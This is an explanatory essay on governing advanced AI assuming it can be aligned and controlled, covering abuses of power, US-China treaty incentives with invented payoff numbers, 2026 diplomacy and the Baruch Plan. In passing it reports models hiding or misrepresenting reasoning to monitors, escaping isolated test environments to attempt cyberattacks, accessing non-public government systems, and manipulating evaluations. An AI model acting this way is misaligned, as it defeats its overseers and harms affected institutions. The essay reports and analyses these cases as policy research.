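# How to govern advanced AI once it can be aligned and controlled: methods and lessons from other powerful technologies

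## What political problem remains if AI can be aligned and controlled?

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, company rules and international agreements that people use to decide who may build and use artificial intelligence, for what purposes and under whose supervision. Much of the debate about the most advanced AI concerns the technical danger that people might build a system with goals of its own and then be unable to stop it. Even if engineers removed that danger, a system that did what its operators intended would give them all of its power, and they might use it against everyone else. Nuclear weapons raised a similar question, because the bombs worked as designed and governments still had to decide who would hold them and who would check on the holders.

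### Terms, and an assumption

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, from drafting contracts to planning experiments. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Definitions vary slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and therefore most economically valuable remote work. Other writers use a more demanding definition, and the difference matters when an argument depends on how much power the system would give someone.

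Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its operators intend. Control means people's ability to direct, correct and stop a system, whatever its goals. A bank has aligned its bookkeeping agent if the agent tries to keep honest books because the bank wants them. The bank has control if its staff would notice the agent falsifying the books and could shut it off. Neither alignment nor control ensures that the operators' purposes are good, since the bank could also align the agent to commit fraud.

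As of December 2026, nobody has solved alignment or control. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models had become very hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders expect a fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models. In September, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported a similar admission in *AI creators race to understand their creations*. The people who build these systems said they do not fully understand them and so cannot fully control them.

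Everything below assumes that engineers have solved both alignment and control. They have not, and they may never do so. The assumption helps isolate the dangers that would remain even then, which better engineering alone will not remove.

### Bengio's two problems

This question rests on a distinction that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio draws in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. The control problem, as he describes it, is that nobody knows how to make AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend and not turn against humans. He calls the second problem the coordination problem, or "the politics of AI". Even if someone found a way to control a superintelligence, he writes, the world would still lack political institutions to stop people from using it against other people on a catastrophic scale.

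Bengio argues that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it would not strictly need to solve the control problem, because everyone could agree not to run the risky experiments. Solving the control problem, however, would not remove the need to solve the coordination problem.

His coordination problem is also broader than the one discussed here. It includes preventing people anywhere in the world from accidentally losing control of AGI, a task that is removed by assuming AI can be aligned and controlled. From here on, "the political problem" means the remaining task of preventing people, companies and states from abusing the power of AI that works as they intend.

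Bengio hopes that the United States and China might cooperate because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both, and he counts a common interest among the conditions for a treaty. But without the fear of losing control, much of that common interest seems to disappear. A state that expects to dominate has less reason to worry about domination than weaker states do.

Bengio wants no single human, corporation or government to be able to abuse the power of AGI. He then gets more specific about companies that co-opt governments, governments that oppress their people and nations that dominate other nations. Together these passages give four abuses of power:

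- A person or small group seizes power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in place without support from the wider elite or the public. A president who lost an election could stay in office behind a machine guard where a human one might have stood aside.
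- A company captures its government. Bengio says the technology lobby has already blocked or weakened legislation in many countries. He also mentions a study at EPFL, a Swiss university, in which the language model GPT-4 out-persuaded ordinary people when it had the target's Facebook page to work from. A company with AGI could aim that kind of persuasion at every member of a legislature in the week before a vote.
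- A government oppresses its people. Autocratic governments, Bengio notes, already use AI and social media for propaganda, and use internet surveillance and face recognition to control dissent. With AGI, a security ministry could give every citizen the attention it now saves for known dissidents.
- A state dominates other states. Bengio's example is a first-strike weapon, possibly a cyberweapon, that future AI might make available to whoever gets there first. He mentions economic domination as well, and at the far end an autocratic world government.

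One of these abuses can enable another. A clique that seizes a government gains its means of oppressing citizens and, if the country leads in AI, of dominating other countries. A remedy for one abuse can also enable another. A government that nationalises AGI to avoid capture by a company acquires the tool it would need to oppress its own citizens.

### An obedient system obeys a bad operator too

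There is a serious argument that progress on alignment makes this political problem worse. The philosopher Simon Friederich gave a simple version of it, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) builds on it. Completely aligned AGI tries, by definition, to do what its operators want, "whatever that is". Superior cognitive skill brings power, so the system's power becomes theirs. People with a monopoly or near-monopoly on such AGI could then hold far more power than any present technology gives, including nuclear weapons. A parliament can pass rules on how the head of government may use the AGI, but if she ignores them, it will still obey her, and other people will have to stop her while she has its help. Friederich compares this arrangement to an army or police force that puts its leader's intentions above the rules.

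Friederich also argues that the danger from aligned AGI lasts as long as the AGI does, whereas the danger from misaligned AGI would fall to almost nothing once engineers knew how to align it and did so. The first operators may be benevolent, but people change once they have power, and sooner or later other people take over. He therefore thinks serious abuse is probable, perhaps inevitable, in the long run.

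Whether catastrophic abuse is inevitable depends on how the yearly risk changes over time, which he leaves open. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, a purely illustrative figure, the chance of getting through a century without such abuse would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it would keep falling towards zero. If institutions reduced the yearly risk fast enough, the chance of avoiding it forever would level off above zero. The argument is therefore stronger as a case against relying on good operators than as a case that nothing can be done.

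Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether avoiding the danger from misaligned AI means facing this one. They use "AGI" for AI that is better than humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, which many people would call superintelligence, and they stipulate that it could overpower humanity. If its goals differ from its makers' goals, it has a reason to do so, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If its goals match theirs, the makers can use it to overpower humanity. That kind of misuse seems to require alignment, because nobody can carry out a ten-year plan for a dictatorship with a system that does not reliably follow the plan.

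Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this apparent dilemma a trade-off, which is a weaker claim. They define alignment as a match between an AI's goals and the goals of some group A, the alignment target. People outside A have no protection, since the system gives their aims no weight. But if A includes every being whose interests count morally, nobody is left outside it. The concept of alignment alone therefore does not entail misuse.

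Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might have goals close enough to ours that it would not seize power, yet be too unreliable to serve a tyrant. It could equally be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic task and still be dangerous on its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, where the system's goals match someone's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as that person's goals change. A would-be dictator wants dynamic alignment because his plans will change over the years. Static alignment is less useful to him, but it can become misalignment when people's goals change.

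The trade-off looks more likely when we consider actual techniques rather than concepts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to shape a language model's behaviour. People compare alternative outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the AI to score well on those predictions. The procedure works just as well if the people giving the ratings have harmful preferences. Anyone who can retrain the model can reward different behaviour, and researchers have found that a small amount of inexpensive further training can undo what the earlier training instilled. The developers of constitutional AI, a related technique in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that their method could make harmful systems easier to train. Even corrigibility, a common aim in safety research, has this problem, because a system that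 people can correct from outside is also one they can repurpose.

How easily someone can misuse AI depends on who they are. Users have to find a gap in the company's defences, whereas the model's designers can simply change it. A government or dictator can coerce the designers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they examined only a few techniques. The political problem requires only the modest part of that conclusion, that reliable obedience is what makes large, deliberate abuse possible. The premise about monopoly matters more. If twenty rivals held comparable AGI, none would automatically control the world, though each might still control its own country.

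They also find that many social measures lower both dangers at once. Slowing a race between developers gives engineers more time for safety and regulators more time to act. External risk assessments and legal liability for harm work in a similar way. For this reason, they put more weight on governance than on narrow technical fixes. Their reasoning seems good, although they admit that nobody can foresee the political setting in which AGI will arrive.

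### Could the system refuse?

An obvious reply is to align AI with something broader than its operator's wishes. Commercial chat models already decline some requests, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that GPT-4 resisted giving answers it had learned to treat as harmful, even when its own designers asked. A highly capable AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse ought to succeed most of the time. The machine guarding the president's palace would then refuse to fire, as a human soldier might.

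Someone has to choose the AI's values. A company that lists the orders its AI will refuse is deciding, for everyone who lives with that AI, which orders are legitimate. If the AI must refuse unlawful orders, a captured legislature can change the law. If it must refuse unjust ones, someone has to define justice, and the US and Chinese governments would define it differently. Whoever controls training can also rewrite the list later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard a world that depends on the good will or tight supervision of designers as unstable, and they also doubt that people would want to buy an assistant that resists instructions. Broad values might still help a great deal against a lone usurper who has no access to training, but they protect against the people who run the training only as far as someone else can check what those people do.

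Friederich tentatively suggests that liberal democracies might aim for AGI that is not aligned with any operator and that resists takeover by individuals, with a place in society a little like that of a constitutional court. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's work suggests an objection. He draws on the republican tradition of political thought, in which people are unfree when someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that someone is kind. A friendly superintelligence would have such power over everybody. Sparrow concludes that, if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to it. The objection is strongest if Friederich's AGI does resist takeover, because a machine that no dictator can overrule may also be beyond the control of an electorate.

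The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig uses "political problem" in a different sense, to mean the problem of peaceful coexistence between humans and AI agents that are themselves political actors. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) describes a situation in which AGI and humanity are each vulnerable to the other. The AGI might come to see people as a threat to its existence, which could lead to all-out war, and efforts to control it might provoke the catastrophe they aim to prevent. This problem does not arise if AI is aligned and controllable, as assumed here, because the AI is then not a separate party. It would return if people deliberately built an AI to resist them.

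### A standard for solutions

Preventing abuse cannot be the only test, because destroying all computers would prevent all four abuses and few people would choose that. Bostrom and colleagues propose a fuller standard and try to avoid picking a moral theory. They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. For example, if someone gives economic equality a weight X today, what weight f(X) should she give it under those circumstances? They call this a vector field, a mathematical term for a space with an arrow at every point. Each arrow represents how priorities should shift from one starting point, and they argue that many of the arrows point the same way. The resulting desiderata fall into four groups.

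| Group | What a good arrangement would provide | Why superintelligence raises the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rapid progress to safe superintelligence; good safety techniques; drastic stabilising measures if catastrophe would otherwise follow; little turbulence | Both the possible gains and the possible destruction are enormous |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone; modest generosity towards many different values; continuity | Everyone bears the risk, and wealth and power could shift abruptly |
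| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings | Digital minds might be cheap to copy in vast numbers |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptable rules | Events could outrun existing institutions and norms |

Allocation bears most directly on the four abuses. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still bears some of its risk. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the gains. Growth could make this affordable. They calculate that 5% of world output would pay everyone $40,000 a year once output reached 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. Under continuity, they include avoiding needless concentration of wealth and power, which is the closest their list comes to naming the abuses directly.

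The population group matters for elections because, if digital minds had votes, whoever could afford to copy them could create enough of them to outvote humans. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A signature or a referendum result would then be much weaker evidence of consent than it is now.

Some of these desiderata make abuse harder to prevent. Bostrom and colleagues say that stabilising the world in an emergency might require a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. An agency strong enough to do that would also be the ideal tool for anyone who wanted to dominate everyone else. The need for speed creates a similar problem, since courts, ratification votes and opposition parties restrain power partly by being slow. Bostrom and colleagues allow for the alternative of slowing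 the technology until slower institutions can keep up.

The desiderata are therefore most useful for checking a solution's downsides. Whether something is a solution depends on how well it addresses the abuses, and no method is likely to deal with all four. For example, inspectors who count AI chips abroad might stop one state from secretly racing ahead of the others but still learn nothing about what a president does with AI at home. Each governance method will therefore be judged by which of the four abuses it addresses.

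## Why would rival states accept limits?

A government that limits its AI gives up power it could have had, and it relies on its rivals to do the same. Bengio names two conditions, though there may be others, for a treaty on such limits to succeed: the parties must have a common interest in it, and each must be able to verify that the others comply.

Bengio thinks rival states share an interest in avoiding extinction by an uncontrolled superintelligence. But this interest can lead them to accept limits only if their governments believe in the danger. He worries that they will treat it as speculative and give more weight to the danger of a rival's supremacy, which is familiar after centuries of armed conflict.

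Verification is difficult because AI is mostly software, which is easy to modify and hide. Bengio thinks this leaves states too mistrustful to agree to a treaty, though he sees some hope in features built into advanced chips.

### The fears that remain once control is solved

Solving control would remove the shared fear of extinction by runaway AI, but rival states would still have reasons to fear an unrestricted race. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon might attack before that happens. Each side also fears domination. Bengio notes that Westerners worry about China turning AI into powerful weapons, and the Chinese worry about the United States doing the same. Even if neither side attacked or won, both could spend a growing share of their income on data centres and weapons just to keep up with each other.

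The US and Chinese governments would also share an interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that, after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep such models from "nonstate actors". That interest doesn't depend on whether AI is controllable. But an agreement to restrict access to the best models would do very little to prevent domination, because the two governments would still have them.

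Domination also differs from loss of control in that one state can benefit from it. A runaway AI would harm the state that secretly built it along with everyone else, whereas a state that secretly broke a treaty could come to dominate a rival that kept it. Both governments therefore have a reason to sign a treaty, to avoid being dominated, and a reason to cheat on it, to dominate the other.

### An illustration with invented numbers

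Suppose two states agree to hold back their AI programmes. If both keep the agreement, each gets a benefit of 3. A state that cheats undetected gets 10. A state that cheats and gets caught gets 0, because its rival resumes its own programme and the advantage disappears.

Suppose first that nobody has solved control, and that a state running a secret programme has a 30% chance of causing a disaster worth −20 to itself and otherwise gains 10. The expected value of undetected cheating is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so the state does better by complying, even without inspectors.

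Suppose engineers have solved control, which removes the chance of disaster. Suppose also that restraint is worth 3 to a state, while cheating is worth 10 if undetected and 0 if detected. If inspectors detect cheating with probability p, a cheater's expected payoff is 10(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good as cheating only if 3 ≥ 10(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.7.

In intermediate cases, undetected cheating is worth 10 − 30r, where r is the chance of disaster. The table below assumes that inspectors who find a secret programme do so before it causes a disaster.

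| Chance of disaster from a secret programme | Value of undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | None |
| 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 10% | 7 | 57% |
| 0% (control solved) | 10 | 70% |

With these numbers, states don't need inspectors if the chance of disaster is at least 23%. Below that, each improvement in control means inspectors have to do better. Safety research might therefore make a treaty harder to keep, even though it is desirable for many reasons.

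Deciding whether to sign a treaty is separate from deciding whether to keep it. Suppose the alternative is an open race in which the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −20. At even odds, the race is worth −5 to each state, and both would much prefer mutual restraint. A state that is 90% sure of winning expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from the race and refuses to sign. Racing and mutual restraint are worth the same to a state with a 77% chance of winning. Two evenly matched rivals could therefore both sincerely want a treaty and still break it if they expected to get away with it.

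Among other things, the example leaves out that governments deal with each other for decades, so one that cheats on AI may lose trade or cooperation elsewhere. These repeated dealings make cheating less attractive, unless a state expects a single success to settle the contest for good and leave no later dealings to worry about.

The example also leaves out third parties. Another country could pull ahead while the two rivals held back, which would make their restraint worth less than 3. But third parties could help by reporting violations or joining sanctions.

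Finally, the example assumes that both states benefit equally from restraint and that neither suspects the other of cheating. A freeze is usually better for the leader. If a freeze were worth only 1 to the state that is behind, that state would keep the agreement only if the chance of detection were at least 90%. Suspicion also makes restraint less attractive. Suppose a state sees a 20% chance that its rival is secretly cheating, and falling behind is worth −10. Restraint is then worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, hardly more than getting caught.

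### The September proposal to slow down

Events in 2026 are only a partial test of this reasoning, because control was still unsolved and states could still have the motive that Bengio relies on.

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of the most capable AI. The leaders of two competitors, OpenAI and xAI, also called for a slowdown. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the calls followed several incidents in which unreleased models escaped the isolated environments where companies were running them, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

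Amodei wanted action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, with China included. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, by Leicht and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how much was still missing. The industry would first have to agree on what "paced" development means. It could limit what models can do, or how much computing power a company uses for new systems compared with running existing ones. Someone would then have to check compliance. Amodei suggested embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with access to a company's internal models, logs and communications. After that, the US government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation between competitors, turn the industry's standard into law so that no company could opt out, and extend the arrangement to other countries.

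Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking for tools that would make such pacing possible. Singer considers the science behind these tools immature and says it is not yet clear which are feasible.

Trump and China both rejected a slowdown. Trump's reason, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026), was that America must stay ahead of China. That same weekend, Xi promoted a China-led network for open-source AI at a New Delhi summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer interpret that response as fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

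Each government thus judged the slowdown mainly by what the other would gain from it, much as Bengio had feared. The fears that remain after control is solved might still produce limits, even though the fear of losing control did not.

But neither government had to accept that the danger was large. Suppose a government puts the chance of disaster at 2%. In the illustration, undetected cheating is then worth 9.4, and the necessary chance of detection is 68%, almost the same as if control were solved, so a government that doubts the danger will bargain as if it did not exist. If the two governments bargained this way, September 2026 gives a fair but discouraging idea of negotiations in a world with controllable AI. Singer thinks China's position could change as its companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. That change would help a treaty now, but only until engineers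 removed those risks.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments did agree on something less demanding. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). US officials kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

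Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both names and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name doesn't mean the talks are specifically about AI far beyond human ability.

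Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that the channel's staffing and what either side should do after an alert were also undefined in mid-November.

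A case in the same article shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If a model did this to a Chinese ministry, officials in Washington would have to decide whether to report it, and officials in Beijing whether to believe it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

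A working channel could prevent such a mistake, and would remain useful even after engineers learned to control advanced AI, because criminals and careless operators would still cause incidents. It would also be easy to accept, since neither government gives up any capability by agreeing to make a phone call. That is probably why the two sides agreed on it within a week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

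The next exchange in the dialogue was due in November, but by 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for it. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session that month, or whether the governments count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

Trump said that he and Xi, at their Shenzhen meeting, thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they did not discuss what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On his return, Bessent said the two sides had also agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

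At a summit with Trump, Xi called for coordination on AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI. The two leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

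An agreement on human involvement could reduce the risk of an accidental war. It would do less to prevent domination, because a president who personally ordered an AI-assisted attack would still be complying with it. It would also be very hard to verify, because someone observing a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither had accepted any publicly known limit on how powerful its AI may become.

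### Would trade restrictions bring China to the table?

Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both sides. The most obvious target for such a threat is China's supply of advanced AI chips.

Suppose a freeze in second place is worth 1 to China and continuing to race is worth 2. China would then refuse the freeze. A threat to cut off its access to chips could change that, because China would do better to accept if losing access reduced the value of racing to 0. The United States could also make the deal worth more than 2, for instance by letting China catch up in some areas. It could combine this better offer with the threat.

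One problem with relying on the threat to stop selling chips is that it may already be losing force. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them because they wanted to build their own. The threat matters less to buyers who are already giving up American chips, and every new restriction gives them another reason to do so. But Bessent also thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States could use this leverage for some time.

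The United States would also have to offer to lift its restrictions, because they are useful in bargaining only if China believes that a concession would end them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. None of the reports on these measures mentions an offer to relax them in return for pacing. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that the restrictions would continue whatever China agreed to.

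China can also retaliate. It supplies rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, and the dispute over those supplies was still unresolved after Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip restrictions among the things that could strain the two countries' improved relationship. Throttling might start a trade war before the two countries could agree on a treaty.

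If only the United States could punish cheating, a pacing deal would restrain China and leave the United States free to break it. More hopefully, China's hold over rare earths gives it some means of enforcing the deal too, though this may not be strong enough. Trade threats from either side could get both governments to sign, but they would not reveal a secret programme, so each government would still need a way to check whether the other was complying.

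### Wagman's pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) says she thinks the two countries could still agree on which catastrophes to prevent. Her examples are AI that copies itself autonomously, speeds up the development of its own successors, evades oversight or enables catastrophic biological or cyber harm. She accepts that Washington and Beijing will probably not agree soon on surveillance, censorship, military uses of AI or the values it should serve. Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body in the same field.

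Under her proposal, the two governments would choose early warning signs in advance rather than set a permanent speed limit. Specified development work would slow or pause if the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it. She suggests signs such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual growth in the use of computing power. The pause has to come before the dangerous capability exists, because afterwards it may be too late to intervene.

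Wagman wants cheating to be detectable enough, and penalized heavily enough, that compliance becomes the better strategy, though she does not expect perfect verification. In the illustration, if a state that gets caught loses 5 through sanctions instead of ending up with 0, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − p) − 5p. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating then falls from 70% to 47%. If the penalty is 10, it falls to 35%. Moderately good inspectors might then be enough, provided that the other parties really would impose the penalty.

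That proviso is a weak point because sanctions on the United States or China are expensive for whoever imposes them, and governments will be tempted to argue that the evidence is inconclusive. Wagman's warning signs make that argument easier. A sudden rise in chip use might mean that a company is training a more powerful model, or only that it has more customers. Most of the other signs appear inside companies. Wagman observes that embedded evaluators can help within a company but do not show the United States or China what the other's companies are doing.

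Limits would also be harder to agree on if AI is controllable. Solving control would remove most of the catastrophes on her list, because they involve AI escaping human oversight. Biological and cyber harm would remain, and the two governments could still want to stop terrorists from causing it. But to prevent domination, the pact would need different warning signs, such as progress towards AI that could disable another country's nuclear forces. A government might secretly want that capability, yet it would have to agree to stop just short of it and believe that its rival was stopping too.

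Her approach is still more promising than asking for trust, and a pause with a defined trigger is easier to negotiate than an indefinite freeze. But a pact aimed at preventing domination would depend much more on inspection and penalties than one aimed at preventing loss of control, because loss of control is a danger to both governments.

### Could aligned AI make the bargain easier?

One hopeful argument is that advanced AI could help to solve the problem it creates. Wars and arms races waste resources, so rivals could usually both gain from a settlement that reflected their relative strength. They often fail to reach one because each side hides what it has and bluffs about what it will accept. Even when they find a settlement, neither may be able to convince the other that it will keep to it once doing so becomes inconvenient.

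Aligned AI might help rival states find a deal, verify it and make their promises credible. It could search through thousands of possible packages of chips, rare earths, tariffs and limits on data centres to find one that both governments prefer to racing. To verify the limits, the two governments might jointly examine an AI system, let it inspect each other's secret facilities, allow it to report only whether the other side was within the limit, and then delete it. This would protect their other secrets better than using a human inspector, who would remember everything she had seen. A government could also make a promise more credible by having an AI system that it could not call off carry out the penalty for breaking it.

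An aligned American system would bluff on behalf of the United States if its operators told it to, so China would have no more reason to believe it than to believe an American diplomat. A joint system could overcome this, but both governments would have to check its training, the computers it ran on and every later change to it, because otherwise one of them could secretly retrain it. AI would therefore make commitments credible only if the governments had already solved much of the verification problem.

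Better information could also make a deal less likely. In the illustration, both states want a treaty when each thinks it has an even chance of losing the race. If an AI system examined both programmes and told the leading state that its chance of winning was 95%, that state would expect a payoff of 8.5 from racing and 3 from restraint. It might then reject a treaty it would have signed without that information.

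Timing is a more serious objection. Bengio writes that deals between people or countries work only when neither side can defeat the other with high enough certainty. He is discussing a possible conflict between humans and AI, but the point applies equally to two states. AI good enough to settle the rivalry between the United States and China by negotiation may arrive at about the same time as AI good enough to settle it by force. If one country gets there first, alignment would not make its government ask the system for a fair compromise rather than a plan to win.

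The hopeful argument is strongest if useful diplomatic AI comes well before decisive military AI, and if both countries get the diplomatic AI at about the same time. That could happen, since drafting a treaty seems easier than disarming a nuclear power. But a government that waits for a better negotiator is betting on the order in which these abilities appear, and it loses its bargaining position if it is wrong. It seems safer to make a simple agreement while both governments still doubt that they would win, and to use AI to improve the terms later. To stop either side from getting so far ahead that it could ignore the terms, the agreement's limits would need to apply while the leading country still had something to fear from the other.

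## What did weapons treaties achieve?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control, but no agreement followed. Governments later signed less ambitious treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and some of these worked. These treaties show when rivals keep promises about a dangerous technology, and which abuses of power such promises can prevent.

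### The Baruch Plan

The American offer began with a committee that Secretary of State James Byrnes set up in January 1946 under two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted its plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The report called it unrealistic to rely on a simple agreement to outlaw the bomb, and said that sending inspectors to check on national programmes held "no promise of adequate security".

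They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as running some kinds of power reactor.

This would have made inspection much easier, because any national enrichment plant would have been a violation and inspectors wouldn't have had to work out whether it was making reactor fuel or bomb material. The Authority would also have spread its plants across many countries, so that no government would gain a large lead if the system collapsed and each seized the plants on its territory. But the consultants wrongly believed it was possible to "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

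President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded a few days later with his own plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the original American plan, Baruch's version and Gromyko's plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
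|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The Authority owns the mines and plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private companies may mine and refine | States keep their plants but may not make or use atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States hands them over in the last stage | The United States disposes of them once controls work | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
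| Violations | Other states are warned and decide what to do | Swift punishment that no state can veto | National law sets the penalties; the veto remains |

Baruch cared most about the veto. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block punishment, even of itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech presenting the proposal. Acheson and others thought he was fighting over the wrong thing, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and the other powers could go to war without the council's permission. The critics seem to be right about great powers. The veto matters more when the violator is a smaller country allied with a great power, as Syria later was.

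The more serious dispute was about who would disarm first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, which would have revealed the Soviet Union's uranium, while the United States kept making bombs until the controls worked. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to a card game. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its uranium supply and of its scientists' progress, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a hidden American veto, because the United States could have left after the early stages having given up very little.

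Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have lost its bombs almost at once, with little assurance that nobody else was building any. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation could guarantee control.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect blocked it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

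Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a fairer sequence would have saved the plan. Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned the locations of targets for American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this trade-off between transparency and security a basic obstacle to arms control.

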